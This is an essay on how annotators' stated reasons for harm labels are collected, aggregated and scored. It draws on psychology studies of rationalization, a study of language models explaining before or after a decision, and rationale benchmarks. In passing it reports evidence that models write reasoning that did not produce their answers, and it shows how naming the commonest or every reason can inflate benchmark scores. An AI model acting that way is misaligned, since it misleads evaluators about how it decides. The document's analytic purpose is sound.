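A project that keeps only accepted reasons can remove the conflicts it was meant to find. In VariErr, Krippendorff's alpha for labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped explanations that the annotators who wrote them no longer accepted. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. The first increase mostly reflects annotators correcting themselves. The second is partly an effect of the filter, which removes a minority's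 reasons whether or not they are mistaken. Finding conflict therefore requires keeping the rejected reasons and a record of who rejected them.

### Personal habits and changed reasons

Some annotators favour one kind of reason across many items. In VariErr, one annotator pointed out that something was missing from the text in 44% of explanations, and another did so in 28%. In LiveNLI, one crowdworker relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

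Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether annotators' habits are strong enough to identify them. They turned each VariErr label and explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted as much as they could of what came from the item itself. A classifier then guessed which of the four annotators had written each annotation. It was right about 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. They found the same pattern in a second dataset, where annotators judged how closely one sentence paraphrased another.

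These styles are stable, but they needn't reflect principles. A simpler classifier was right 50% of the time using features such as an explanation's length and its use of negation, quotation and words like "might". The main classifier also had access to the labels, and annotators differ in which labels they prefer. If one annotator cites privacy for half of all harmful requests, she may care about privacy more than her colleagues do, or "privacy" may be the word that comes to her first. Her answer on a single request is weak evidence for either explanation.

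The same annotator can also change her reason without changing her label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports this in 157 of its 850 text-and-picture pairs, and a change in both in another 414. The picture often contained details that the text had left out, so a new reason may have been a response to new evidence. The classification was also imperfect, since a second person who checked 101 pairs agreed with the first on 89% of them.

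An annotator's explanations can have a recognizable style over 50 items even if her reason for any one label depends on what she happens to notice. Projects can use how often her reasons change on repeated items as a baseline for comparing annotators. If she often names a different reason when she sees the same request a month later, then two annotators who name different reasons may not actually disagree.

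### A procedure for harmful requests

These methods can be adapted to sort differences about harm into the five meanings set out at the start. Suppose several annotators label a request harmful but give different reasons.

1. **Collect the reasons during labelling.** Each annotator writes down every reason that she thinks counts, in her own words, and marks one as the main reason. This alone will resolve many differences in emphasis.
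2. **Merge different wordings.** One person groups reasons that look alike, and the annotators who wrote them confirm or reject the grouping. If the authors of "fraud" and "a phishing text" both say they meant the same thing, they differed only in wording.
3. **Run an acceptance round.** After a few weeks, each annotator sees all the remaining reasons without names, including her own. For each one, she answers two questions: is it true of this request, and does it count towards harm? If annotators accept each other's reasons, they differed in emphasis. If someone rejects her own reason, it was probably a slip.
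4. **Check the categories.** Annotators may accept the same reason but file it under different headings, such as fraud and privacy. In that case the categories overlap, and the project should redefine them or let annotators choose several.
5. **Change the request.** Where someone still rejects a reason, the researchers write a version of the request in which only that ground remains. For deception without theft, they could use the bank's fake fraud texts for training its own customers. If only the annotator who objected to deception calls that version harmful, her principles conflict with her colleague's.
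6. **Remove the stated reason.** The researchers write another version without the ground that an annotator cited. If she still calls it harmful when none of the grounds she accepts remains, her stated reason probably didn't produce her verdict.

An annotator who cites the customer's age may be sincere even if she still objects when the customer is 30, because the fraud alone is enough to make the request harmful. To learn whether age matters to her, the researchers have to remove the other grounds for objecting too.

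Often only one annotator in a pair will reject the other's reason. An annotator who cares only about financial loss will say that deception doesn't count, while a colleague who objects to deception will probably accept that loss counts too. A single agreement score for the pair wouldn't show this, so the project should record each person's answers separately.

Annotators may also give different verdicts on the changed requests because their thresholds differ. Asking them to rate severity as well as choose a label would help identify these cases. If two annotators rank the versions in the same order but start labeling them harmful at different levels of severity, as *DisaBench*'s annotators seem to have done, they differ only in their thresholds.

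Of the harm datasets described earlier, *SalamahBench* comes closest to an acceptance round, but its annotators saw at most one proposed category for each prompt. The dataset therefore can't show whether an annotator who confirmed one category would have confirmed another just as readily.

The full procedure would take a lot of annotators' time. VariErr's four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item, without having to judge altered versions. The number of judgments also grows with the square of the number of annotators. If each writes one reason, four annotators make 16 judgments per item and ten make 100. A large project would probably have to run the later steps on a sample of requests, chosen from those where annotators gave the same verdict but their reasons still differed after merging.

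## Are the reasons people state the ones that moved them?

An annotator's stated reason may not have influenced her verdict. Psychologists have tested for this since the 1970s, mostly with choices far removed from content moderation. They change something that affects people's answers, ask people to explain those answers, and see whether anyone mentions what changed.

### Stockings and detergent

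Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. (The researchers found this by accident, after trying to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

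In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions that the pairs were meant to influence. For example, some memorized "ocean" and "moon" before being asked to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Across eight tests, memorizing the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may well have been right, because about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. The students overlooked a cause, but we can't tell from the experiment which of them were wrong.

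Nisbett and Wilson also described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part. These outsiders predicted much the same influences that participants had reported, including the mistaken ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, often from ideas they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, it is plausible to like stockings for their knit but not for their place on the right of the table.

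If annotators do the same, two of them could both write "fraud" about the bank message because everyone knows fraud is a good reason to object to it. High agreement on reasons would then show that annotators share ideas about what makes a good reason, even if different features of the message had caught their attention.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the experiments don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and participants in other experiments may have correctly named a more important cause than the one being studied. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. Harmful requests also differ from the stockings. No pair of stockings was better than the others, so any reason that cited quality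 was false. The bank message really is an attempt at fraud, so "fraud" is a true reason to object to it even if it isn't what prompted the annotator's verdict.

### Two runaway trains

Moral judgments might be easier to explain than shopping choices, since people expect to have to defend them. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) tested this online with about 5,000 people. In one story, Denise can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, Frank can save the five only by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into the train's path. Of the people asked, 89% judged Denise's action permissible and 11% judged Frank's permissible.

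The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why. An answer only had to name any factual difference between the stories and claim that it mattered, but 70% of the 330 answers they scored failed. Some people said they had gone by gut feeling, which Trace and Kolstoe suspected some ethics committees of doing too. Others wrote that five lives outweigh one in Denise's case and that killing is wrong in Frank's, without explaining why the numbers didn't justify what Frank did or why the ban on killing didn't apply to Denise.

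Either half of that last answer would look like a good rationale if an annotator had judged only one of the stories. The answer's weakness appears only when someone compares the two, and most annotation projects collect a reason for one item at a time.

The 70% figure leaves out another 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. One assumption was that a man's body can't stop a train. This contradicts the story, but anyone who believed it had a good reason to tell Frank not to push. About 231 of the included answers failed to give an adequate reason, so the failure rate would be 39% if all the excluded people had adequate reasons and 83% if none did.

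A further pair of stories differed only in whether the one person's death was a means of saving the five or a side effect. Under the principle of double effect, this difference matters morally. More people accepted the death as a side effect (72%) than as a means (56%). Hauser and colleagues later found 68 people who had judged the two stories differently in this way, but could score only 23 of their explanations, 20 of which failed to identify the difference between the stories.

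People seem to know about some of their principles, though. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that participants generally did mention two other distinctions that affected their judgments, between acting and failing to act and between harm with and without physical contact. An annotator may therefore be right that she objects to deception without realizing that she objects more when someone uses the victim as a means.

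### The harmless story that few people believed

In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for disapproving. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32% said so by the end. Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for keeping a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. The study was never formally published, but *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes it as the cornerstone of Haidt's theory that moral judgments come mainly from intuition.

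Royzman and colleagues thought the students had reasons that the interviewer had refused to accept. They interviewed 28 students of their own, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Most of the 21 then dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed the behaviour would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of the students who had contradicted themselves said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm was possible.

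In another study of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts can't be wrong. Four of the 14 had disapproved of what the siblings did, and after interviews only one still disapproved and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency.

People can also believe that nobody came to harm and still have a reason to object, because the act could have caused harm. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. In a version of the story about first cousins, people who thought harm had been more likely also judged the behaviour more wrong (correlation 0.64). Either judgement could have influenced the other, but people also judged such acts more harshly after the researchers drew their attention to harms that might have happened.

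Some studies still find dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which Royzman's method of screening out people with reasons wrongly excluded participants 50% of the time. A different method reduced wrongful exclusions to below 10% and still found some dumbfounding. In interviews about four stories for *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), people admitted to having no reason 17% of the time and simply declared that the act was wrong 9% of the time. Estimates of dumbfounding range from about 2% in Royzman's study to 68% in Haidt's, if everyone who still disapproved at the end of Haidt's study counts as dumbfounded.

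Royzman and colleagues make a good case that most of the students had reasons, but this doesn't establish that the reasons came before their verdicts. They concede that people may infer harm from a feeling that something is wrong. If a student felt revulsion and then decided that the siblings would surely suffer, she sincerely believes her reason, but it didn't produce her verdict.

The more practical lesson for annotation projects may be that people drop reasons when they think the person asking won't accept them. If a form lists only harms that have already happened, an annotator who objects to a risk may tick "other" or nothing at all, and so look dumbfounded in the data even though she has a reason.

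### Defending the opposite view

Experiments on "choice blindness" test explanations more directly, by secretly swapping what people chose for what they rejected. In the first, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice, but in three of 15 rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some participants explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had.

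Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate how much they agreed with 12 statements, then to read out and explain three of their ratings. By then, a hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden now saw her rating beside a statement that it should be permitted.

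Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversed statement. Raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their ratings, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but participants still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

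These participants were explaining a rating they had not given. They may still have had good reasons for their original answers and forgotten them. Hall and colleagues also point out a difficulty for Haidt's theory. If a gut feeling had produced the original opinion, the reversed one should have felt wrong. They suggest that many people can see merit in both sides of a hard question.

An annotator who goes back to explain a finished label is in a similar position, because she can read the label and make a case for it. Collecting reasons during labelling should reduce the problem but probably won't eliminate it, since the participants in the park had rated the statements only minutes before.

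### Can a late reason be a good one?

A reason can be sound even if an annotator thought of it after the verdict. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, without any thoughts that seemed to lead to it. Mathematicians could check the idea without knowing how he arrived at it, and researchers can check a reason such as "fraud" against the bank message in the same way.

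Moral philosophers often deliberately start with an intuition and then look for reasons to support it. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that many philosophers test principles against intuitions about particular cases, and that some openly try to turn those intuitions into a system. They suggest this may be continuous with what ordinary people do when they rationalize. The method can be respectable if the philosopher is willing to give up an intuition that no defensible principle supports. Looking only for arguments on one side is worse, even if some of those arguments turn out to be good.

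For some purposes, a sound reason is enough. When a moderator deletes a post, the user wants to know which rule it broke, and a later court applies the reasons in a judge's opinion whether or not they first persuaded the judge. But to predict how an annotator or a model will judge the next request, researchers need to know what produced the last verdict.

### Models that explain before and after

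With a language model, researchers can control whether the reasons come before or after the decision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. In one condition the model reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other it decided first and then explained.

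Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist, which means that they appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The other half were deontological, which here means that they appealed to duties, rights or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues then calculated a simple score:

lean = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

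A score of 1 means that every reason was consequentialist, and −1 that every reason was deontological.

| Average across models | Reasons, then decides | Decides, then explains |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Lean, dilemmas about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Lean, dilemmas about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Chose the larger group, where sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

Overall, consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total when models reasoned first and 62% when they explained afterwards. (The abstract describes the reasoning before a decision as favouring deontological principles, but the average is slightly on the consequentialist side of zero.)

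Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first may rely on learned associations about groups such as doctors and criminals, then justify the decision by its outcomes. That would be rationalization much like the human kind. But models that reasoned first also made different decisions, saving the larger group considerably more often. The two sets of reasons therefore partly explain different choices, and both could be accurate. A better test would keep the decision fixed by showing a model a choice it had already made and asking for a new explanation. Researchers could also show it the opposite choice, as in the park experiment.

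Models saved the larger group less often when their stated reasons referred more to outcomes. This can happen because some reasons for saving the smaller group are categorized as consequentialist. For example, a model's stated reason for saving one doctor instead of five criminals can be the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as consequentialist even though four more people die.

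Across models, the reasons given before a decision were also more strongly correlated with how often a model saved the larger group than the reasons given afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that step-by-step reasoning is more faithful than a later explanation, though they accept that a correlation can't establish what caused the decision. They also cite earlier evidence that models don't consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write. A model might settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it, in which case the reasoning would predict the answer very well without having influenced it.

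Training affects the stated reasons too. Samway and colleagues compared each of six models trained to deliberate before answering with a similar model that lacked this training. In five of the six pairs, the deliberating model appealed more to outcomes in its reasons. So models don't all reason the same way before they answer, and these results may not hold for newer models, since the ones tested are now at least a year old.

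*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five newer models for a verdict and the ethical framework behind it. On a dilemma much like Denise's, all five said diverting the trolley was permissible and labelled their framework "utilitarian". Most of the people in the study by Hauser and colleagues would have agreed with the verdict, and some of them also cited the number of lives saved. But most people said Frank may not push a man to save the same number of lives, so the number can't have been their whole reason. A model's label on a single dilemma is likewise weak evidence of how it decides.

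### What a matching reason shows

Suppose an annotator and a model both call the bank message harmful and give "fraud" as the reason. That reason is sound, but the annotator's verdict was based on the deception, and the model's on the word "passcode".

The model and the annotator would disagree about other requests. If a bank asked for a text warning customers never to share a passcode, the model would flag it and the annotator wouldn't. If a scammer asked for a text telling a customer to read out "the six digits we just sent you", the annotator would object but the model wouldn't flag it.

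When an annotator and a model may both have come up with their reasons after reaching a verdict, matching reasons show that they justify the verdict similarly, but are only weak evidence that they reached it similarly. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, outsiders' explanations matched the participants', even though the outsiders hadn't made the choices. A language model has had ample opportunity to learn from human writing which reasons people find plausible. Mismatched reasons are also weak evidence that the two reached the verdict differently, since both could react to the same deception and then one could write "fraud" and the other "exploitation".

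## What does a score against one gold reason reward?

Most rationale benchmarks count how often a model's reason matches an annotator's, but a match is weak evidence that the two reached their verdict in the same way. How informative a match is depends on where the gold reason came from and how researchers compare other answers with it.

### Making the gold reason

The cheapest way to get a gold reason is to ask one annotator and treat her answer as correct, as most builders of legal datasets did before RAVE. The gold reason then depends on which annotator happened to get the item.

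When several annotators give reasons, researchers usually take a vote. In the *HateXplain* dataset (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), the majority's label became final, except on 919 posts where all three annotators chose different labels, which the researchers left out of their analysis. Workers then highlighted words in the hateful or offensive posts that could justify the final label. The researchers tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but couldn't always do so. Some workers were therefore justifying a label someone else had chosen, much like the people in the park who defended opinions they didn't hold.

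Each of these posts ended up with two or three sets of highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) combines them into one gold rationale by keeping every word marked by at least 50% of the annotators who supplied highlights. This rule keeps a word that only one annotator marked if two people highlighted the post, but drops it if three did.

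### Counting shared words

Researchers compare a model's highlights (M) with the gold highlights (G) in two main ways. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the gold rationale, with recall, the share of the gold words that the model found:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

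IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

Both run from 0 to 1. A common variant, IoU F1, first turns each comparison into a pass or a fail. Highlights pass if their IoU is above 0.5 and get no credit if they fall just short.

Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees as "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. If a word needs two votes out of three, the gold rationale has six words: "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists". "Idiot", "refugees" and "culture" drop out because only the second annotator marked them. Scored against those six words, the annotators and two models come out like this:

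| | Words marked | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator (hate speech) | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second annotator (offensive) | 8 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Third annotator (hate speech) | 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Model trained on majority highlights | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model trained on averaged highlights | 9 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The first annotator happened to mark exactly the six gold words, as did the first model, which gets full marks. The second annotator noticed the insult and the mention of refugees, and she barely passes. Marking one more word outside the gold set would have lowered her IoU to 0.5, which is a fail. The second model marked every word that any of the three people had marked, which lowers its IoU by a third. "Idiot" is surely part of what makes the post offensive, but marking it counts as a mistake under this gold rationale.

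These measures became standard through *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that put seven existing datasets into one format. Exact matching seemed too harsh to DeYoung, Jain and colleagues because an extra word spoils the match but usually doesn't change the meaning, so they borrowed IoU from computer vision. They didn't claim that their measures were the best available, and they preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board" because they gave no single metric priority. They also allowed an item to have more than one human rationale, and a model passed if its rationale overlapped enough with any of them.

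The distinction DeYoung and colleagues draw between sufficient and comprehensive highlights also matters a good deal for harm. Sufficient highlights contain enough evidence to support the label, while comprehensive highlights contain all of it. Many annotators had marked only enough to be sufficient. If an annotator stops after marking one good piece of evidence, a model that correctly marks a different piece loses precision. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive highlights for parts of several datasets. Their annotators' highlights agreed fairly well, with kappa between 0.62 and 0.85, although on some datasets the comparison was with a majority that the annotator had helped to form. Most of the tasks also had an answer to find, such as whether a source supports a claim.

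The benchmark measured faithfulness separately, by deleting words and watching the model's confidence in its verdict:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

Faithful highlights should score high on the first and low on the second. Neither calculation needs a gold reason.

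Later researchers used the same measures, sometimes with less caution. Eilertsen and colleagues' method, SRA, trains BERT, a small language model from 2018, to focus on the words that annotators highlighted. They reported "2.4× better explainability" in their abstract, based on an IoU F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier system. The results on faithfulness were mixed. Among the six systems that took their highlights from the model's attention weights, SRA ranked first on sufficiency but fourth on comprehensiveness. Most of the improvement in "explainability" therefore came from matching the annotators more closely, which is what the researchers had trained the model to do.

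A rationale can fail because of its length alone. Mathew and colleagues took the five words a model weighted most heavily as its rationale, because annotators marked about five on average. If IoU is calculated over the whole set, no choice of five words can pass against a gold rationale of two words (at most 2/5 = 0.4) or ten (at most 5/10 = 0.5).

### Expected scores for the bank message

The arithmetic is simpler when annotators pick a category. Suppose a benchmark contains many requests like the bank message, on which annotators split 50/30/20 among three true grounds. If the gold reason is one random annotator's answer, another annotator matches it 38% of the time, as in the opening example, while a model that always names the most common ground matches it 50% of the time. If the gold reason is the pool's most common answer, an annotator matches it 50% of the time and the model matches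 it 100% of the time.

Real projects often ask three people, which falls between the two. At least two of the three name fraud in 50% of such panels, credentials in 21.6% and exploitation in 10.4%. In the remaining 18%, all three name different grounds, and the middle column leaves those panels out.

| Answer | Gold: one random annotator | Gold: majority of three | Gold: commonest in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
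| Another annotator's answer | 38% | 41% | 50% |
| Always fraud | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Always exploitation | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| All three, if the gold reason only has to be included | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, if the answer has to be the same | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's advantage over the annotator doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of annotators who name each ground, and p_max is the largest share, then:

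p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + …) = p_max

The left side is how often two annotators match, and the right side is how often the most popular answer matches one annotator. The most popular answer always does at least as well, and it does better unless all the grounds people name are equally popular. So humans could score 38% on a benchmark while a model scores 50% only by learning which explanation is most common, and the model would appear to explain harm better than people do. Learning this takes some knowledge of how people talk about harm, but a model that names exploitation, which is just as true, scores 20% or less.

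When explanations are free text, researchers must also choose what counts as a match. They often give the explanation and the gold reason to a second language model, called a judge, and ask whether the two match. A model that lists every ground will always pass if the explanation only has to include the gold reason, and always fail if it must give only that reason, even though its explanation is the most complete.

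Scoring the grounds with F1, as if they were words, rewards the stranger strategy of naming fraud and credentials but leaving out exploitation. Suppose again that the gold reason is one random annotator's answer. A model that names only fraud has an expected score of 0.5. A model that names all three grounds has perfect recall but a precision of one third, so it also scores 0.5. Naming fraud and credentials is the best strategy because the answer contains the gold reason 80% of the time and scores two thirds when it does, for an expected score of about 0.53.

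A check for inclusion is also easy to exploit, because a model could recite every category in a usage policy in reply to every request. To prevent this, the judge would have to take marks off for false reasons, but it can't identify those from a single gold reason. If the gold reason is fraud, neither "exploits an old person" nor "infringes copyright" matches it, even when the first is valid and the second is false. With a rubric that listed all the valid reasons, the judge could distinguish them.

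### When every reason loses the vote

In the 18% of panels where three annotators name three different grounds, each ground loses its vote 2 to 1. This is partly because the form has room for only one answer, so the count treats every ground an annotator left out as one she rejected. In an acceptance round, all three annotators would probably accept all three grounds of the bank message.

But the same thing can happen when annotators really disagree. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write messages from a fake dating profile to find out whether their boyfriend would cheat. The first annotator objects to the deception but thinks the boyfriend has no claim to privacy in what he writes to a stranger. The second thinks a white lie is acceptable here but that a secret test invades his private life. The third objects only to playing on his feelings, which the other two consider harmless.

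| | Deception counts | Invasion of privacy counts | Manipulation counts | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second annotator | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third annotator | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No (2–1) | No (2–1) | No (2–1) | Yes (3–0) |

The request is unanimously harmful, and there is no majority for any reason why.

Legal scholars call a similar problem the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager (1986) identified in courts with several judges. In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points. Another accepts only that there was a valid contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken one. Each point wins 2 to 1, so a court that votes point by point will find him liable, even though only one of the three judges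 thinks he is.

The contract case requires every point to hold, while a request is harmful if any one ground holds. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, note that the paradox arises with either kind of reasoning. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition wins 2 to 1, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice. The dating request has the same structure, with "safe" in place of the sacrifice and "no deception", "no invasion of privacy" and "no manipulation" in place of the conditions.

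List and Pettit proved that no similar voting rule avoids this difficulty. Suppose a group must judge at least two claims, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its denial, and each member's judgments are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. A procedure that accepts any combination of such judgments, gives all members equal weight and treats every claim by the same rule cannot guarantee that the group's judgments will also have those properties. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this as the first of many such theorems.

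The theorem applies to a project that holds one vote on the label and separate votes on the reasons. The winning reasons may not support the winning label, and there may be no winning reasons at all. Highlights can fail in the same way. If three annotators mark entirely different words, no word reaches 50% and the gold rationale is empty. The training formula Eilertsen and colleagues use skips posts with no gold words, so their model would learn nothing about reasons from the posts where annotators' highlights differ most.

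A project can avoid the inconsistency by letting one set of votes decide the label, but either choice has a drawback. If the votes on grounds decide, the project must label the dating request safe, against the view of every annotator. Using the votes on the label instead gives a verdict without a majority reason. Kornhauser and Sager argue in *The Many as One* (2004) that in such cases a group can order its reasons by voting or order its outcomes by voting, but it can't do both. Their earlier paper, *The One and the Many* (1993), suggested that judges in this position should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the rationale matters more.

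Sometimes the reasons shouldn't count at all. In another of their examples, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. Lisa prefers the ribs. Voting on reasons would send them to the rib restaurant, since two of the three care most about quality and two think the ribs are better. That would be absurd, because two of them want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager explain the difference by separating preferences, on which each person has the last word, from judgments, which can be right or wrong by some outside standard.

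Annotation projects are often unclear about whether they collect preferences or judgments. A platform that wants to know what its users would rather not see is collecting preferences, so it can count the labels and has little use for a gold reason. If it wants to know whether a request is harmful under a policy, it is collecting judgments. It then matters that the reasons support the verdict, and it makes sense to call a reason correct, which it doesn't for preferences.

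### A high score from random words

If scores against a gold rationale measured how well a model understood its verdicts, one would expect models that are equally good at the verdicts to have broadly similar scores. On HateXplain they don't. The models that Muscato and colleagues compared include these:

| Method and the highlights used in training | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
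| HateXplain's own model, averaged highlights | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 |
| MRP, majority highlights | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 |
| MRP, any annotator's highlights | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| SRA, majority highlights | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 |
| SRA, averaged highlights | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 |
| SRA, random words | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 |

(MRP is a two-stage method. The model first learns to fill in annotators' highlights that the researchers have hidden, then learns to label posts.)

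The first four models get about 70% of the labels right, and their IoU F1 ranges from 0.120 to 0.539. Part of that range may come from how the researchers extracted highlights from each model, since they tried two methods and one worked better on this dataset. The choice of metric also matters, since MRP's token F1 hardly changes between its two versions while its IoU F1 more than triples.

The model in the last row has the highest IoU F1, 0.557. This result is hard to interpret, and doesn't prove the metric worthless, because Muscato and colleagues say only that the training words were "randomly sampled". If they sampled from the whole post, the words would have had little to do with the annotators' reasons. HateXplain's annotators highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and posts average about 23 words, so a random choice of 5.5 words would share about 1.3 with the gold rationale, for an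 IoU of roughly 0.13. It would be surprising if a model learned to match annotators from that. If they sampled only from words that annotators had highlighted, the model was trained on part of a human rationale, and its high score is much less surprising. The second reading seems more likely, though the paper doesn't settle it.

The paper also doesn't specify which reference the researchers used to score this model. Presumably they used their standard one, the majority vote with a threshold of 0.5.

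There are other reasons not to make too much of the 0.557. It comes from a single run, and it beats the SRA model trained on majority highlights by only 0.018. (That model's 0.539 matches the average Eilertsen and colleagues reported over five runs, which varied by about 0.005.) The random-word model also labels posts less accurately, and two other models beat it on token F1. On the Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, its IoU F1 is 0.373, against 0.716 for the majority-highlight model, though both have an accuracy of 0.904. A model therefore probably learns less from random words than from majority highlights. But a developer who compared models only by IoU F1 on HateXplain would have judged the random-word model's explanations the best.

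Annotators might not do well on this test either. Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for the Portuguese ones. The English figure is below the 0.5 that a model needs to pass, so if one annotator's highlights were the gold rationale, many other annotators would fail. Muhumuza and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.57 on HateXplain posts with split labels, so the figure seems to depend heavily on which posts and annotators researchers include.

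One alternative is to show people a model's highlights and ask whether they make sense. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the highlights on 40 posts from 1 to 5, and agreement was low. One post jokes that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches". Two people rated the highlights 4 for plausibility, and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1. Leaving out "sandwiches" may explain some of the low ratings, since the stereotype depends on that word. Four of the five gave a 4 to the highlights on a more openly hostile post, which was about Muslims.

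### Scorers that prefer a polite explanation

Unlike highlights, free text can explain why a word is harmful, but it is harder to score. As Vecchi, Britto and colleagues note in *HARM* (2026), measures that count shared words, such as BLEU and ROUGE, correlate poorly with people's opinions of an explanation. Measures that compare meanings can carry racial, gender and religious biases. Many researchers now use judges, or reward models trained on human preferences, neither of which needs a gold reason to score an answer. However, judges are known to favour long answers, which would help a model that lists as many grounds as it can.

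Vecchi and colleagues tested whether such scorers recognize a good explanation of hate speech. They began with 30,899 social media posts from an existing dataset in which people had noted whether a post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Four language models then explained each post three times, with more information each time:

1. The model saw only the post.
2. It also saw whether annotators considered the post offensive.
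3. It also saw the targeted group and the stereotype.

One of the posts reads "Dark Humour is like a job Not everyone gets it". The joke relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment, and any explanation of what is wrong with it has to mention that stereotype. An explanation of the third kind should therefore usually be better than one of the second.

Most of the time, the scorers did not rate the third explanation above the second. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, gave the third a higher score in 28% of comparisons, and another reward model, URM, did so in 23%. The language models acting as judges averaged 11%. Random choice would give 50%. Ties may have lowered the judges' figure, because a judge that marks on a short scale will often give two explanations the same score.

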